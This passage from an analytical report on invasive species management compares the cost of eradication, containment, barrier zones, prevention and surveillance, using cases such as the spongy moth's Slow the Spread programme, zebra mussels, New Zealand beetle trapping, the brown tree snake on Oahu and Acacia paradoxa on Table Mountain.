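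Slowing can also be worthwhile when little land is left to protect. A shorter strip has less damage to postpone, but it also fills sooner, so the manager pays for fewer years. The table applies the moth's figures, at a discount rate of 4 per cent, to strips of different lengths. The last column shows the most that a manager should pay each year, per kilometre of front, to cut the speed from 21 kilometres a year to 3.43.

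| Uninvaded land ahead | Years to fill, uncontrolled | Years to fill, slowed | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 2.4 | 15 | $8,400 |
| 100 km | 4.8 | 29 | $17,700 |
| 500 km | 24 | 146 | $90,000 |
| Endless | – | – | $167,000 |

The amount worth spending to slow an invader drops sharply as the uninvaded land runs out. Slowing it late is therefore worthwhile only if a barrier zone costs less than this to run. The American programme gives some idea of the cost.

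### The Slow the Spread programme

Since 2000, the Forest Service and its state partners have run a barrier zone called Slow the Spread against the moth. Traps baited with the female's scent locate new colonies ahead of the front. Aircraft then spray most of these colonies with synthetic scent, so that males cannot find females, or with a bacterium that kills feeding caterpillars. By June 2023, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *Slowing the spread* (2023), the programme had about 62,000 traps and had treated 10 million acres.

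The same announcement gives the reduction in speed as 83 per cent. That would cut the model's 21 kilometres a year to about 3.6, which is between the two optimal speeds. Another estimate gives an average of 2.6 kilometres a year over the programme's first two decades, a cut of 87 per cent against a target of 60 per cent. If that is more accurate, the programme has slowed the moth a little more than Sharov and Liebhold's figures would justify. Both percentages compare the front's present speed with its historical speed, not with the speed of an untreated front in the same years, so some of the reduction could have other causes.

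The published costs are older than the speeds. Tobin's *Cost Analysis and Biological Ramifications* puts federal funding at $8–10 million a year from 2000 to 2007, and the states added another 25 per cent, for a total of about $10–12.5 million a year. According to the U.S. Forest Service's *Lymantria dispar Digest*, the programme prevents the infestation of 7 million acres a year, or about 28,000 square kilometres. If the programme slows the front by 17 kilometres a year, the front must be roughly 1,600 kilometres long, and the programme cost $6,000–8,000 a year per kilometre of front. By the table above, slowing the moth at that price would be worthwhile with only 50 kilometres of forest left to protect. The moth still occupies only about a third of its possible range in the United States.

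Spending does not have to be even along the front. The West Virginia Department of Agriculture reported no treatments in the state's part of the zone in 2025, although the action area there covers 3.8 million acres and trapping continued.

The damage figure of $380 per square kilometre per year is a simplification, because the moth's damage comes in outbreaks. Coleman and Liebhold describe regional outbreaks that come every five to ten years and last one to three. Wisconsin had a longer outbreak, its most destructive on record, which began in 2019, stripped 375,000 acres of forest in 2023 and ended in 2025, according to the state's forest health newsletter, Field Notes. An annual average can represent these outbreaks over a long period and a large area, but it is a poor guide to what a given county gains from a few years' delay.

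### Edges and corners

An invasion front stays the same length as it moves along a uniform strip, but its length varies in real landscapes. In *Optimal spatial control of biological invasions* (2012), Epanchin-Niell and Wilen account for this by modeling the invader on a two-dimensional grid and finding the cheapest plan for controlling it over time. Their main result is that it can be worthwhile to reshape an invasion, or to use features of the landscape, so that less of its edge is exposed. They also advise concentrating control in the direction where spread would do the most long-term damage.

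Removal and containment can work together. Suppose an infestation is a square block, 10 kilometres on a side, with an arm 1 kilometre wide and 10 kilometres long sticking out of it. Holding the edge costs $1,000 per kilometre per year, or $25,000 per kilometre in present value at a 4 per cent discount rate. The damage and clearing costs are the same as the moth's.

| Plan | Clearing | Holding the edge | Remaining damage | Total |
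|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear everything | $3.4m | 0 | 0 | $3.4m |
| Hold everything | 0 | $1.5m | $1.0m | $2.5m |
| Clear the arm, hold the block | $0.3m | $1.0m | $0.95m | $2.3m |

The arm has 9 per cent of the infestation's area but a third of its edge, so it is worth clearing even though the block is not. The cheapest plan is to eradicate the arm and contain the block, which a manager would miss by choosing one strategy for the whole infestation.

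The place where an invasion starts matters for the same reason. In the middle of a plain, the block alone has 40 kilometres of edge to control, compared with 30 if one side lies against the sea and 20 if it sits in a corner. Chalak and colleagues' *Economics of controlling invasive species* (2017) divides a landscape into cells and lets the manager either eradicate the invader within a cell or control the cell's border. It finds that an infestation at the boundary of the region is more likely to be worth eradicating or containing than one in the interior, where giving up is more often best. The shorter edge is probably part of the explanation.

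### Barriers that leak

Chalak and colleagues' main addition is to treat spread as random instead of fixed, which makes less intensive control optimal. In some cases the best strategy switches from eradication to containment, and in others from containment to abandonment. A planner who assumes a fixed rate of spread may therefore recommend more control than is worthwhile.

Chance affects containment more severely if the barrier itself is unreliable. Chalak and colleagues find that containment is then not feasible in the long term, though it can still be the best temporary measure. Even a barrier with a 95 per cent chance of holding each year has only a 36 per cent chance of holding for 20 years and an 8 per cent chance of holding for 50. The programme can continue after a single breach, but only if someone finds and removes the new colony.

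In *The role of barrier zones in controlling invasive species*, White and Hastings set up 96 landscapes of six connected chambers, put 75 flour beetles in the first chamber of each, and followed them for four generations. After each round of movement, they removed some or all of the beetles from the chambers chosen as a barrier. Widening the barrier generally did more to stop the spread than removing a larger share of the beetles, although a barrier of three chambers worked little better than one of two. But under every treatment, including the most intensive, beetles reached the last chamber in at least one landscape and failed to reach it in at least one other.

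The experimenters kept the beetles in identical boxes and could count every one. Managers in the field can see much less, and they usually have only one invasion to learn from. White and Hastings point out that a weak programme may therefore look successful by luck. The least intensive treatments also had the most variable results, so luck is a bigger problem for cheap programmes.

### Where to treat along the front

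Sharov and Liebhold take the cost of each speed of spread as given. Later models calculate it from the invader's biology, which also shows where crews should work. The simplest plan is a barrier zone where crews remove every colony ahead of the front. Lampert and Liebhold (2023), in *Optimizing the use of suppression zones for containment of invasive species*, use a model of continuous space to find the cheapest way to distribute treatment. They confirm that the best plan often includes eradication in land the invader has not yet taken over. Under some conditions it also includes a suppression zone, a band between the invaded and uninvaded land where treatment thins the population without eliminating it.

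Whether containment beats eradication depends on how hard the invader is to remove when it is scarce, which also determines whether the last individual is worth removing. If the cost of removing each individual is the same in sparse and dense populations, as with a large and conspicuous plant, a barrier zone is enough. If that cost rises as the invader becomes scarce, it can be cheaper to thin the denser population behind the front so that fewer seeds or insects reach the barrier.

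Lampert (2024), in *Optimizing strategies for slowing the spread of invasive species*, extended this approach to moving fronts. The calculation starts with a profile of the invader's density across the front and finds the treatment needed to hold every point to a target speed. It then adjusts the density slightly at one point after another, keeping any change that reduces the yearly cost. Repeating this for many target speeds produces the cost curve C(v).

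Placing treatment well makes it much cheaper to slow the spongy moth. Slowing the front to 220 metres a year while keeping its natural shape costs $278,000 a year for each kilometre of front. With the best shape, it costs $56,000, a fifth as much. The cheaper plan spreads mating disruption over a wide band that includes land where the moth is below its Allee threshold and some land where it is above.

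That threshold also determines the best speed. Using a 1996 estimate that slowing the front by one kilometre a year is worth $16,000 per kilometre of front, Lampert finds three different answers for three assumptions about the threshold:

| Allee threshold, relative to carrying capacity | Best speed | Change from the natural 12 km/year |
|---|---|---|
| High | −2.4 km/year | Front retreats |
| Middle | 4.8 km/year | 60 per cent slower |
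| Low | 9.6 km/year | 20 per cent slower |

The high threshold makes the moth easier to control because more of its new colonies are too sparse to survive. The biological estimates that Lampert cites, combined with the slow population growth assumed in these runs, fit the high and middle cases but not the low one, so they don't settle whether the United States should slow the moth or drive it back. Raising the discount rate from 4 to 10 per cent changed Sharov and Liebhold's answer by only 0.65 kilometres a year. Uncertainty about how sparse colonies behave therefore complicates the choice between slowing and reversing the spread more than uncertainty about the discount rate does.

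In the generic version of the model, if an invader is so hard to find that the number removed per dollar falls in direct proportion to density, the cost of halting the front is infinite, though slowing it remains possible. To drive back an invader that is somewhat easier to remove, crews should treat a narrow band at the edge of the dense population very intensively and the sparse area in front of it more lightly.

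In Lampert's model, the front advances smoothly, with no chance events and no colonies at unpredictable distances, but the actual programme spends much of its effort finding such colonies. According to *Recent developments in Lymantria dispar spread* (Walter and Liebhold, 2023), no one has yet built a realistic spread model that could optimise the programme's treatment decisions. The fivefold saving therefore shows how much placement can matter, but it is not a forecast of what the Forest Service would save. Lampert also repeats the word "concave" for a cost curve that has to be convex, but this error does not affect the speeds, which come from matching the curve's slope to the $16,000 benefit.

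### Planning ahead against the mountain pine beetle

Crews with a limited budget also have to decide which colonies to leave for later. The mountain pine beetle is native to western North America, but in its latest outbreak it crossed the northern Rocky Mountains into Alberta's boreal forest, from which it could spread east across Canada. Alberta spent about 500 million Canadian dollars on slowing it between 2004 and 2017 and removed about 1.5 million trees. Its crews surveyed from the air each year and removed infested trees near the leading edge, using the latest detections and short-term forecasts to set priorities.

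Hudgins, McIntosh and colleagues (2026), in *The value of looking ahead*, compared this approach with longer planning in a simulation of 2024 to 2034. They divided the forest into squares of 5 by 5 kilometres and tested three ways of spending the same yearly budget:

- Reactive treatment picks the squares that most reduce this year's infestation.
- Forecast-based treatment also projects the spread to 2034, but assumes that nobody will treat anything in later years.
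- Full planning chooses the treatments for all 11 years together, so that each takes account of the others.

The table shows the infested area under each plan as a share of the area without any management.

| Budget | Reactive | Forecast-based | Full planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Baseline | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Double | 0.23 | 0.30 | −0.12 |

The measure evidently counts growth from the starting area, since it falls below zero when the infestation shrinks. Full planning at the baseline budget does better than reactive treatment at twice that budget. Forecast-based treatment at half the baseline budget does better than reactive treatment at the full baseline budget. Compared with no management, reactive treatment did not shorten the beetle's eastward advance over the period. Forecast-based treatment shortened it by 100 kilometres, and full planning by 120 kilometres.

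Canadian guidance on the beetle includes the slogan "If you're not early, you're too late", and the reactive plan follows it closely, treating 97 per cent of its sites as soon as crews detect them. The longer plans also treat most sites early, but they give up sites in the core so that crews can repeatedly treat a few near the leading edge that would seed distant colonies. In the first years they do worse than the reactive plan, which could make them hard to defend to anyone who judges the programme by annual results.

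The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The reactive plan simplifies real practice, since the agencies in Alberta and Saskatchewan did look one to three years ahead. Hudgins and colleagues also generated the pattern of possible long-distance spread before solving for the best plan, so the full planner uses advance information that no manager has about where beetles from each square could land. The beetle's range has also recently shrunk in much of the area, so the model may exaggerate how fast the beetle would now spread. But the plans ranked in the same order in almost every test with different assumptions. The exceptions were at high budgets, where reactive crews could treat nearly every dangerous site and so had less need to choose among them.

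For an agency with limited expertise, the middle option looks most useful. It took seven or eight minutes to solve, compared with up to 36 hours for the full plan, and achieved about half the full plan's improvement over reactive treatment.

### Containment as a fallback

The invasion curve presents containment as the next step when eradication is no longer possible. *A review and refinement of the concept of containment* (Grice, Murphy and colleagues, 2020) found that this view is common but poorly supported in the research and management literature on invasive plants. Programmes often did not define containment or specify its boundary, which makes it hard to tell whether they had worked.

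Seeds travel partly at random, so some will cross any boundary. Containing a plant therefore generally requires being able to eradicate it locally wherever it gets out. Grice and colleagues conclude that many infestations are "no more amenable to containment than to eradication".

Containment requires removing new colonies outside the boundary, so its value as a fallback depends on why eradication was impossible. If the infestation was too large, containment can still work, because a new colony is small and crews may be able to remove it. If eradication failed because nobody could find the last plants or kill all their seeds, crews will have the same problem at every breach. Slowing the spread is less demanding than strict containment, because a missed colony reduces the delay but doesn't eliminate it.

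The spongy moth is a good candidate for a barrier zone on these grounds. It was too widespread to eradicate long before Slow the Spread began, but its colonies are easy to trap and tend to die out when sparse. Coleman and Liebhold count 26 states in which agencies have eradicated local populations since 1967. Miconia in Hawaii is a poor candidate because scattered trees are so hard to find, which hinders containment as well as eradication.

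## How much should be spent on prevention and on searching?

All the models so far assume that the invader has arrived and that the manager knows about it. Managers can also spend money on keeping an invader out, or on searching for it before anyone has seen it. In most years this spending produces no visible benefit, because no invader would have come anyway or because the searchers find none. Its value depends on what would have happened without it, so estimating that value requires a model.

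### One lake and one power plant

Zebra mussels are small freshwater mussels that travel between North American lakes on boats and clog the water pipes of power plants. *An ounce of prevention or a pound of cure* (Leung, Lodge and colleagues, 2002) models a lake with one such plant, where the mussels arrive at random. In the model, prevention lowers the chance that they arrive, and control clears them from the pipes once they have.

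The model's method is stochastic dynamic programming, which adds chance to the kind of equation that Olson and Roy use and solves it by working backwards from the final month. In that month nothing follows, so the best action is easy to find for every condition the lake might be in. For each earlier month, the manager picks the action with the highest total of that month's gain and the value of the conditions that might come next, each weighted by its probability:

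W(s, t) = max [w + Σ P(i) W(i, t + 1)].

W(s, t) is the value of a lake in condition s in month t, w is that month's output minus all costs, and P(i) is the chance that the lake will be in condition i next month, given the action chosen.

The model's chance of invasion was estimated from 95 lakes in Michigan, of which 56 per cent were still free of mussels after seven years, a rate of 0.7 per cent a month, or about 8 per cent a year. Nobody can clear an infested lake, but the plant can treat its pipes with a toxin that kills 95 per cent of the mussels in them. Each treatment costs $1.6 million. In the model the plant does best with one treatment a year, in September, whereas the real plant that supplied the data was using two.

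Prevention is worth paying for if it costs less than the reduction in the probability of invasion multiplied by the difference in value between a clean lake and an invaded one. By this rule, cutting the monthly risk by a tenth, from 0.7 to 0.63 per cent, is worth up to $27,000 a month, or $324,000 a year. These figures imply that a clean lake is worth about $39 million more than an invaded one.

Leung and colleagues compare this with the $825,000 in total that the US Fish and Wildlife Service gave the states in 2001 to prevent and control all aquatic invaders in all lakes. Three lakes with power plants would justify spending more than that. The researchers conclude that the country was spending too little on prevention.

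The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The $324,000 is the most that a 10 per cent cut is worth, not what it costs, and in 2002 there were no estimates of what prevention cost or how well it worked. The case depends on the judgement that a full-time inspection station would cost less. The $825,000 also covers only one agency's grants, and most lakes have no power plant. The equation, as printed, doesn't discount later years, which makes prevention look better. But the damage figure covers only the plant. It omits harm to native mussels, most of which were already endangered, though it also omits any benefit from the clearer water that zebra mussels can produce.

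A second, invented example in the same paper shows how much the planning period matters. Over 25 years, a lake that started with the invader and had the best possible control was worth half as much as one that started without it and had the best prevention. Over five years, the best plan for the uninvaded lake was to spend nothing on either prevention or control. By that measure, an official who plans only as far as the next election would be acting sensibly in spending nothing. Even the 25-year plan never cut the risk to zero, because each further reduction cost more than the last.

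### What prevention buys

If the risk never reaches zero, the invader eventually arrives. At 0.7 per cent a month, the average wait is about 12 years, and cutting the risk by a tenth extends it by 16 months. At $324,000 a year, the plant's owners and neighbours would pay up to $4.3 million for that delay. Kaiser and Roumasset's *Optimal Public Control of Exotic Species* also describes prevention as buying time before control costs begin, and adds that if arrivals grow with trade, spending on prevention has to grow too. The mussels are still spreading. According to the Washington Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Protecting Washington's waters* (2025), inspectors have intercepted them on boats at the state border, and quagga mussels, a close relative, have turned up in the Snake River in Idaho.

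How prevention money is divided can matter as much as the total. Epanchin-Niell (2017), in *Economics of invasive species policy and management*, reviews models in which the last dollar spent on each route of entry should prevent the same amount of damage. Inspectors would then look hardest at the riskiest cargo. In one model of US plant imports, grading exporters by risk and inspecting the riskiest more often could cut the number of infested shipments let through by a fifth with no extra staff. Part of the gain came from exporters who cleaned up their shipments to earn a better grade. In another model, an international rule that wooden pallets must be treated against beetles produces more than $11 billion in net benefits for the United States by 2050, the largest figure in the review.

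### How many traps?

Some invaders get past prevention, and the cost of removing them depends on how soon they are found. More searching finds populations while they are smaller and cheaper to remove, but each extra trap or survey saves less than the one before. The best search budget is the one where another dollar of searching saves exactly a dollar in removal and damage.

In *Optimal surveillance and eradication of invasive species in heterogeneous landscapes*, Epanchin-Niell, Haight and colleagues (2012) built a general model of this trade-off for places where new populations keep arriving and nobody knows how many there are. For the spongy moth, they priced a trap at $47.78 and eradication at $29,357 per square kilometre. In *Designing efficient surveys*, Berec, Kean and colleagues (2014) used nearly the same prices for a 100-by-100-kilometre region in which one new colony starts each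 year. A colony's radius barely changes for four years, then grows at a rate that rises towards 1.5 kilometres a year.

The table shows the yearly cost, calculated from the 2012 prices and that growth curve. The calculation assumes that crews place the traps at random and that a trap inside a colony always detects it.

| Traps | Trapping cost | Average colony when found | Eradication cost | Total |
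|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5,000 | 72 km² | $2.12m | $2.13m |
| 1,000 | $48,000 | 14 km² | $0.41m | $0.45m |
| 3,000 | $143,000 | 6 km² | $0.18m | $0.32m |
| 10,000 | $478,000 | 3 km² | $0.08m | $0.55m |

About 3,000 traps is best. Using 10,000 costs less than using 100, so with this moth it is safer to search too much than too little. If a colony arrives only once every ten years, the best number falls to about 800, because crews have to cover the same ground to find a tenth as many colonies.

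Bogich, Liebhold and Shea (2008), in *To sample or eradicate*, modelled a programme against the same moth in which managers must find and eradicate every isolated colony by the end. For any programme longer than a year, searching throughout was better than waiting until the end. The best trap density depended mainly on how fast colonies grow, and was highest for moderate growth. Slow-growing colonies stay small and cheap to eradicate, so finding them early saves little, while very fast-growing ones soon become large enough for even sparse traps to catch.

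Bogich and colleagues also found that two US states were using far more traps than the model recommended, and suggest that managers' aversion to risk may explain it. Leung and colleagues, by contrast, found too little spending on prevention for lakes. Underspending on prevention in one programme therefore doesn't show whether another is searching too little.

Managers have more freedom over where to put the traps. Berec and colleagues compared random placement with several kinds of grid and found little difference in cost in most cases. The exception was when there were only a few, very sensitive traps, and moving them between years helped. Trappers can therefore move a trap from a swamp to a more likely spot nearby without harming the survey.

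### Beetles in New Zealand

Heavy searching is most justified where an invader would do great damage and arrives by a few known routes. *Designing cost-efficient surveillance strategies for early detection of invasive species* (Epanchin-Niell, Brockerhoff and colleagues, 2013) models wood-boring beetles and bark beetles that reach New Zealand in packing timber. The country inspected its trees for damage but had no trapping programme for these insects. The model covers four port cities and 18 types of beetle, which differ in how fast they spread and how much they harm plantations and street trees. It takes the odds of successful eradication from 34 past campaigns against wood-boring insects, most of which failed, and assumes that managers attempt eradication only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

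The best programme sets about 10,000 traps a year for 30 years, at a present value of $54 million. It reduces total costs, including damage, from $776 million to $476 million. In the model, the expected number of new species is only 0.065 a year, or about two over the 30 years, and four-fifths of species do little damage. Nearly all the traps will catch nothing of interest. The programme is still worthwhile because a rare damaging species could spread through the country's forests for decades.

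Most of the gain comes from the first few traps:

| Traps a year | Net benefit |
|---|---|
| 50, at equal density in the four ports | $69m |
| 1,000, in the best places | $227m |
| about 10,000, in the best places | $300m |

Fifty traps would cost less than $1 million over the 30 years and return about $90 for each dollar spent. The full programme of 10,000 traps returns between $6 and $7. An agency that can't afford all 10,000 should still buy some, and leaving out the last few thousand would sacrifice the least benefit.

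The best trap density is highest in Tauranga. It receives half as many beetles as Auckland, but its urban area is only about a sixth of the size, so each trap there guards against more expected damage. Spending on eradication is low when there are few traps, because by the time anyone finds the beetles, eradication is no longer worth attempting. Spending rises as more traps make eradication possible, then falls as the populations found get smaller. Low spending on eradication can therefore mean that surveillance is working either very well or hardly at all.

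Epanchin-Niell and colleagues had to guess many of the inputs. When they varied these one at a time, trapping was always worthwhile, and the best number of traps stayed above 1,000. The discount rate mattered most, because the model counts damage for 75 years after an invasion.

The New Zealand plan uses the same number of traps every year. *The economic benefit of time-varying surveillance effort for invasive species management* examines whether such plans undervalue early searching. According to Epanchin-Niell, searching hardest at the start can be better if new arrivals are rare, because the first surveys find the invaders that have built up undetected and later surveys only need to find new arrivals.

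### The brown tree snake on Oahu

Traps attract insects, but finding a hidden snake may require people to search on foot at night, which changes the advice on how much to spend on prevention and on searching. Since reaching Guam in the 1940s, the brown tree snake has wiped out most of the native birds there, and it often causes power cuts by climbing on electrical equipment. Inspectors have caught eight of the snakes at entry points on Oahu, Hawaii's most populous island, and some may have got past them.

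Kaiser and Burnett (2010), in *Spatial Economic Analysis of Early Detection and Rapid Response Strategies*, divided Oahu into about 38,000 squares of four hectares and supposed that one snake had escaped from an entry point. The population grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and spreads 1.6 kilometres a year, fastest along roads. Searching a square clears it but costs $11,700 on average. Over 30 years, the present value of search costs and damage comes to:

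| Strategy | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Search part of the island at random | $450–750m |
| Do nothing | $371m |
| Search the whole island once, at the best time | $251m |
| Search only in the fifth year | $227m |
| Search a square once this year's damage there exceeds the cost | $101m |
| Best targeted search found | $77m |

Random searching is worse than doing nothing, while the best plan saves $294 million by searching only a tenth of the island. This is because snakes do much more damage in some squares than in others. A square can hold 200 snakes, which do about $24,000 of damage a year if it has a main power line, twice the average cost of a search. In a square that contains only habitat of the elepaio, a native bird, they do about $1,300 of damage a year, and a search would cost several times what it saved that year.

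The best plan begins in the ninth year with a single square. The simpler rule, which waits until a search would pay for itself within the year, begins in the twelfth and achieves more than 90% of the saving. Planning ahead is worth $24 million here, proportionally far less than against the mountain pine beetle, because most of the benefit comes from choosing the right places.

The model is more useful for deciding where to search than when. To begin in the ninth year, a manager would have to know when the first snake arrived, and on Oahu nobody knows whether one has. The model also assumes that a search finds every snake in the square. Teams have searched three times in Hawaii after credible sightings and found none, but they may have missed snakes that were there. The damage figures are uncertain too. The draft by Kaiser and Roumasset implies about a third as many power cuts per snake. If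 so, the snakes in a full square with a power line would do less damage in a year than the average search costs, and that year's damage alone would justify searching only the squares that are cheaper to search.

Even so, Kaiser and Burnett make a good case for some searching away from the ports, along roads and power lines and in crowded districts. At the time, search teams went out only after a sighting, and the rest of the money went to keeping snakes out.

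### A simple search model

The models above have many parts, so it is hard to see how the best budget depends on growth. The model below is an illustration made for this report, with invented numbers.

New populations arrive at a rate of b per year. Each starts at size 1 and grows to size exp(gt) after t years. Searchers detect each population at a rate of h = ke, where e is yearly spending on search and k is the detection rate per unit of spending. Removing a population costs c times its size when found.

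The chance that a population is still hidden after t years is exp(−ht). If h is greater than g, this chance shrinks faster than the population grows, and the average size at detection is

∫ h exp(−ht) exp(gt) dt = h/(h − g).

Searching can keep the average population size small only if the detection rate, h, exceeds the growth rate, g. Otherwise, the few populations that stay hidden grow so large that only the carrying capacity limits the average.

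The yearly cost is h/k for searching plus bch/(h − g) for removal. It is lowest where 1/k = bcg/(h − g)², which gives

h = g + √(bckg).

Suppose one population arrives every five years (b = 0.2), removing one at its starting size costs $1 million, and each $1 million spent per year on searching adds 1 to the detection rate.

| Growth rate g | Best search budget | Average size when found | Yearly removal cost | Total yearly cost |
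|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.8m | 2.6 | $0.5m | $1.3m |
| 1 | $1.4m | 3.2 | $0.6m | $2.1m |
| 2 | $2.6m | 4.2 | $0.8m | $3.5m |
| 5 | $6.0m | 6.0 | $1.2m | $7.2m |

The first part of the formula, g, is the detection rate needed to keep pace with growth. The second is the margin above it, which depends on arrivals and removal costs. For a fast-growing invader the first part dominates, so how often it arrives has little effect on the best budget. Doubling arrivals raises that budget by 16 per cent when g is 0.5, but by only 7 per cent when g is 5.

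Preventing one arrival saves its average removal cost, which in the table is $2.6 million for the slowest invader and $6 million for the fastest. If the agency searches less than it should, populations are larger when found, so prevention is worth more.

Outcomes vary widely around the average. When g is 5 and the budget is $6 million, searchers find half of all populations before they double. Only about one in 250 grows to more than 100 times its starting size, but these populations account for 40 per cent of the expected removal cost. With one arrival every five years, an agency would probably never see a population grow that much, and its budget would look excessive.

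### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out discounting, one of two omissions that make little difference to the budget for a fast invader. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, g in the formula becomes g − 0.05, which lowers the slowest invader's budget from $0.82 million to $0.75 million and the fastest's by about 1 per cent. If an invader grows more slowly than the discount rate, it is cheaper to postpone finding it, which agrees with Olson and Roy's test for removal.

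The formula also leaves out the damage that a population does before anyone finds it. If each unit does damage D a year, the best detection rate becomes g + √(bk(cg + D)). With D at $1 million, the budget rises from $0.8 million to $1.05 million for the slowest invader and from $6 million to $6.1 million for the fastest.

Saturation matters much more. Without a limit on growth, the formula gives a best budget of $5.3 million a year against a fast invader that arrives once in 50 years, because the cost of an escaped population could grow forever, but real invaders run out of room. If growth stops at 100 times the starting size, and a population that large costs $100 million to remove or live with, the best budget for the fastest invader falls from $6 million to about $3.7 million when one arrives every five years. That is no longer enough to keep pace with its growth. The budget for the slowest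 invader barely changes.

A limit on growth also means that it can be cheapest not to search at all. If K is the limit as a multiple of the starting size, searching is worthwhile only if

bck(K ln K − K + 1) > g.

With the numbers above, the slowest-growing invader is not worth searching for if its maximum size is less than about 4 times its starting size. For the fastest-growing invader, the threshold is about 14 times. For a limit of 100, searching stops being worthwhile once g exceeds about 72, when a population doubles every three or four days and is usually full-sized before any affordable search could find it. The best budget therefore rises with the growth rate at first and later falls to zero. Bogich and colleagues found a similar rise and fall because their traps catch large colonies more easily, whereas in this illustration a large population is no easier to find than a small one.

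The cost of searching also varies. Blackburn and Epanchin-Niell found that each survey point costs less when points are closer together, mainly because crews drive less between them. That favours a few dense surveys over many sparse ones, and can make a very small programme poor value.

Farmers, hikers and householders report many new invaders for free, and Epanchin-Niell cites work on weeds in which such reports greatly reduced the cost of eradication. In the illustration, the agency does not need to pay for any search if the public would find the slowest invader within about 15 months on average. It is also not worth paying to find an invader that nobody can remove, slow down or guard against.

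## What if nobody knows how far the invader has spread?

Most of the advice so far depends on the size of the invasion, which managers seldom know. They know where crews have found the invader, but its real range is usually larger. They therefore have to estimate its place on the invasion curve, and they tend to place it too early.

### Why records understate an invasion

Sun, Everts and colleagues (2026), in *Dark invasions as cryptic components of biological invasions*, use the term "dark invasions" for the parts of an invasion that are missing from the records. They give six causes:

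- People mistake the invader for a native. An introduced reedgrass spread through North America unrecognised because native reeds belong to the same species, until genetic tests told them apart.
- Nobody knows where the species is native. This is common in the sea, where ships moved animals around for centuries before anyone mapped them.
- Surveys miss it. DNA in the water revealed Asian carp near Chicago in places where attempts to catch them had failed.
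- It stays rare for years before it spreads, so it looks harmless.
- Its effects go unmeasured. Only about 10 per cent of non-native species have documented ecological impacts.
- The law leaves it out. The European Union's rules on invasive species exempt rainbow trout, a farmed fish that can displace native ones.

Agencies rarely survey for a species that seems harmless or is on no list, so gaps in the law and in the evidence of harm affect estimates of how far it has spread. Sun and colleagues expect the six causes to reinforce one another more often than they cancel out. They do not estimate how much larger the typical invasion is than its record, and they doubt that any single measure could capture this. A manager therefore knows that the recorded extent is probably too small, but not by how much.

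### The value of finding out

The value of information is the expected saving from learning something before deciding. Suppose a weed covers either 100 or 1,000 hectares, with equal probability. Eradication would cost $1 million at the smaller size and $10 million at the larger, an average of $5.5 million. Containment, including the damage from the weed that remains, would cost $3 million or $5 million, an average of $4 million. A manager who has to choose without knowing the size should contain the weed. A manager who knew the size would eradicate the small infestation for $1 million and contain the large one for $5 million. That averages $3 million, instead of $4 million, so knowing the size is worth $1 million.

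In general, if a is the action and x the true extent, the value of perfect information is

min<sub>a</sub> E[cost(a, x)] − E[min<sub>a</sub> cost(a, x)],

where E means the average over all the extents that the manager thinks possible. The first term is the cost of the best single action chosen in ignorance, and the second is the average cost when the manager can match the action to the extent. In the example, the whole saving comes from the small infestation. If the weed covers 1,000 hectares, the manager contains it with or without a survey.

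### A shrub on Table Mountain

In *Contain or eradicate?* (2011), Moore, Runge and colleagues applied this method to *Acacia paradoxa*, a thorny Australian shrub whose only known South African population grows on Table Mountain in Cape Town. Crews had mapped about 295 hectares of it and then found another 15, which brought the estimate to 310 hectares.

The manager can eradicate the shrub, contain it or do nothing. Eradication takes 20 years because the seeds survive in the soil, and its cost rises in proportion to the infested area. Containment means searching a strip around the edge every year while the shrubs inside go on doing damage. Either is more likely to fail as the infestation grows. If eradication fails, the manager falls back on containment.

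If the manager knows the extent, eradication is the cheapest choice up to 777 hectares, containment from 777 to 2,465 hectares, and doing nothing above that. At 310 hectares, the expected cost is 8 million rand for eradication, 12 million for containment and 146 million for doing nothing.

Moore and colleagues then treated the 310 hectares as uncertain. They judged that the crews were much more likely to have missed shrubs than overcounted them, so they assumed the true extent was between half and five times the estimate, with the estimate itself the most likely value. The table shows the effect. The average extent and the failure rates in the last column are calculated from their assumptions.

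| | Extent known to be 310 ha | 310 ha is only the best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average extent | 310 ha | 672 ha |
| Chance that eradication fails | 10% | 42% |
| Chance that containment fails | 0.2% | 5% |
| Expected cost of eradication | 8m rand | 33.6m rand |
| Expected cost of containment | 12m rand | 32.8m rand |
| Largest estimate at which to eradicate | 777 ha | 296 ha |

The limit for eradication drops from 777 to 296 hectares mainly because the error is lopsided. Under these assumptions the true extent averages more than twice the estimate, so an estimate of 359 hectares implies an average true extent of 777 hectares. The rest of the drop, from 359 to 296 hectares, comes from the worst cases. At 1,550 hectares, eradication has a 98 per cent chance of failing, and the manager would pay for a 20-year campaign and then for containment. Symmetric error would probably have lowered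 the limit much less.

The estimate of 310 hectares is just above the new limit, so containment becomes the better choice, but only by 0.8 million rand, or about 2 per cent. Doing nothing looks much more expensive than containment or eradication, but the figure of 146 million rand for it is probably too high. That figure is based on the shrub spreading 100 metres a year. Moore and colleagues also assume that the shrub arrived 120 years ago and has spread at a constant rate. A round patch that reached 310 hectares in that time would have spread only about 8 metres a year, and at that rate doing nothing would cost roughly 15 million rand. Eradication would still be the cheapest option for a known 310 hectares, and Moore and colleagues find that the spread rate does not affect the choice between eradication and containment.

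### When a survey is worth its cost

Knowing the shrub's exact extent would save 2.6 million rand, or 8 per cent of the expected cost. That is much less than uncertainty added, which was enough to raise the expected cost fourfold, because most of the increase reflects the possibility that the infestation really is large, and a survey cannot make it smaller. A survey saves money only when its result changes what the manager does.

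The saving is therefore greatest when the estimate is close to the limit for eradication, as it is here. If the estimate were below about 155 hectares, even five times that area would be under the 777-hectare limit, so eradication would be the right choice whatever the survey found. Crews would still need to find the shrubs to remove them, but there would be no reason to postpone the decision.

Moore and colleagues allow 454 rand per hectare for a year's search of the containment strip. At that rate, 2.6 million rand would pay for one search of about 5,700 hectares, so a survey of the slopes around the known infestation could well be worth its cost. But 2.6 million is an upper limit on the survey's value, because a real survey misses some plants and the shrub keeps spreading during it. Over a one-year survey, a patch of 310 hectares would grow by less than 2 per cent if the shrub spread 8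 metres a year, but by a fifth if it spread 100 metres a year, which could easily cancel a saving of 8 per cent.

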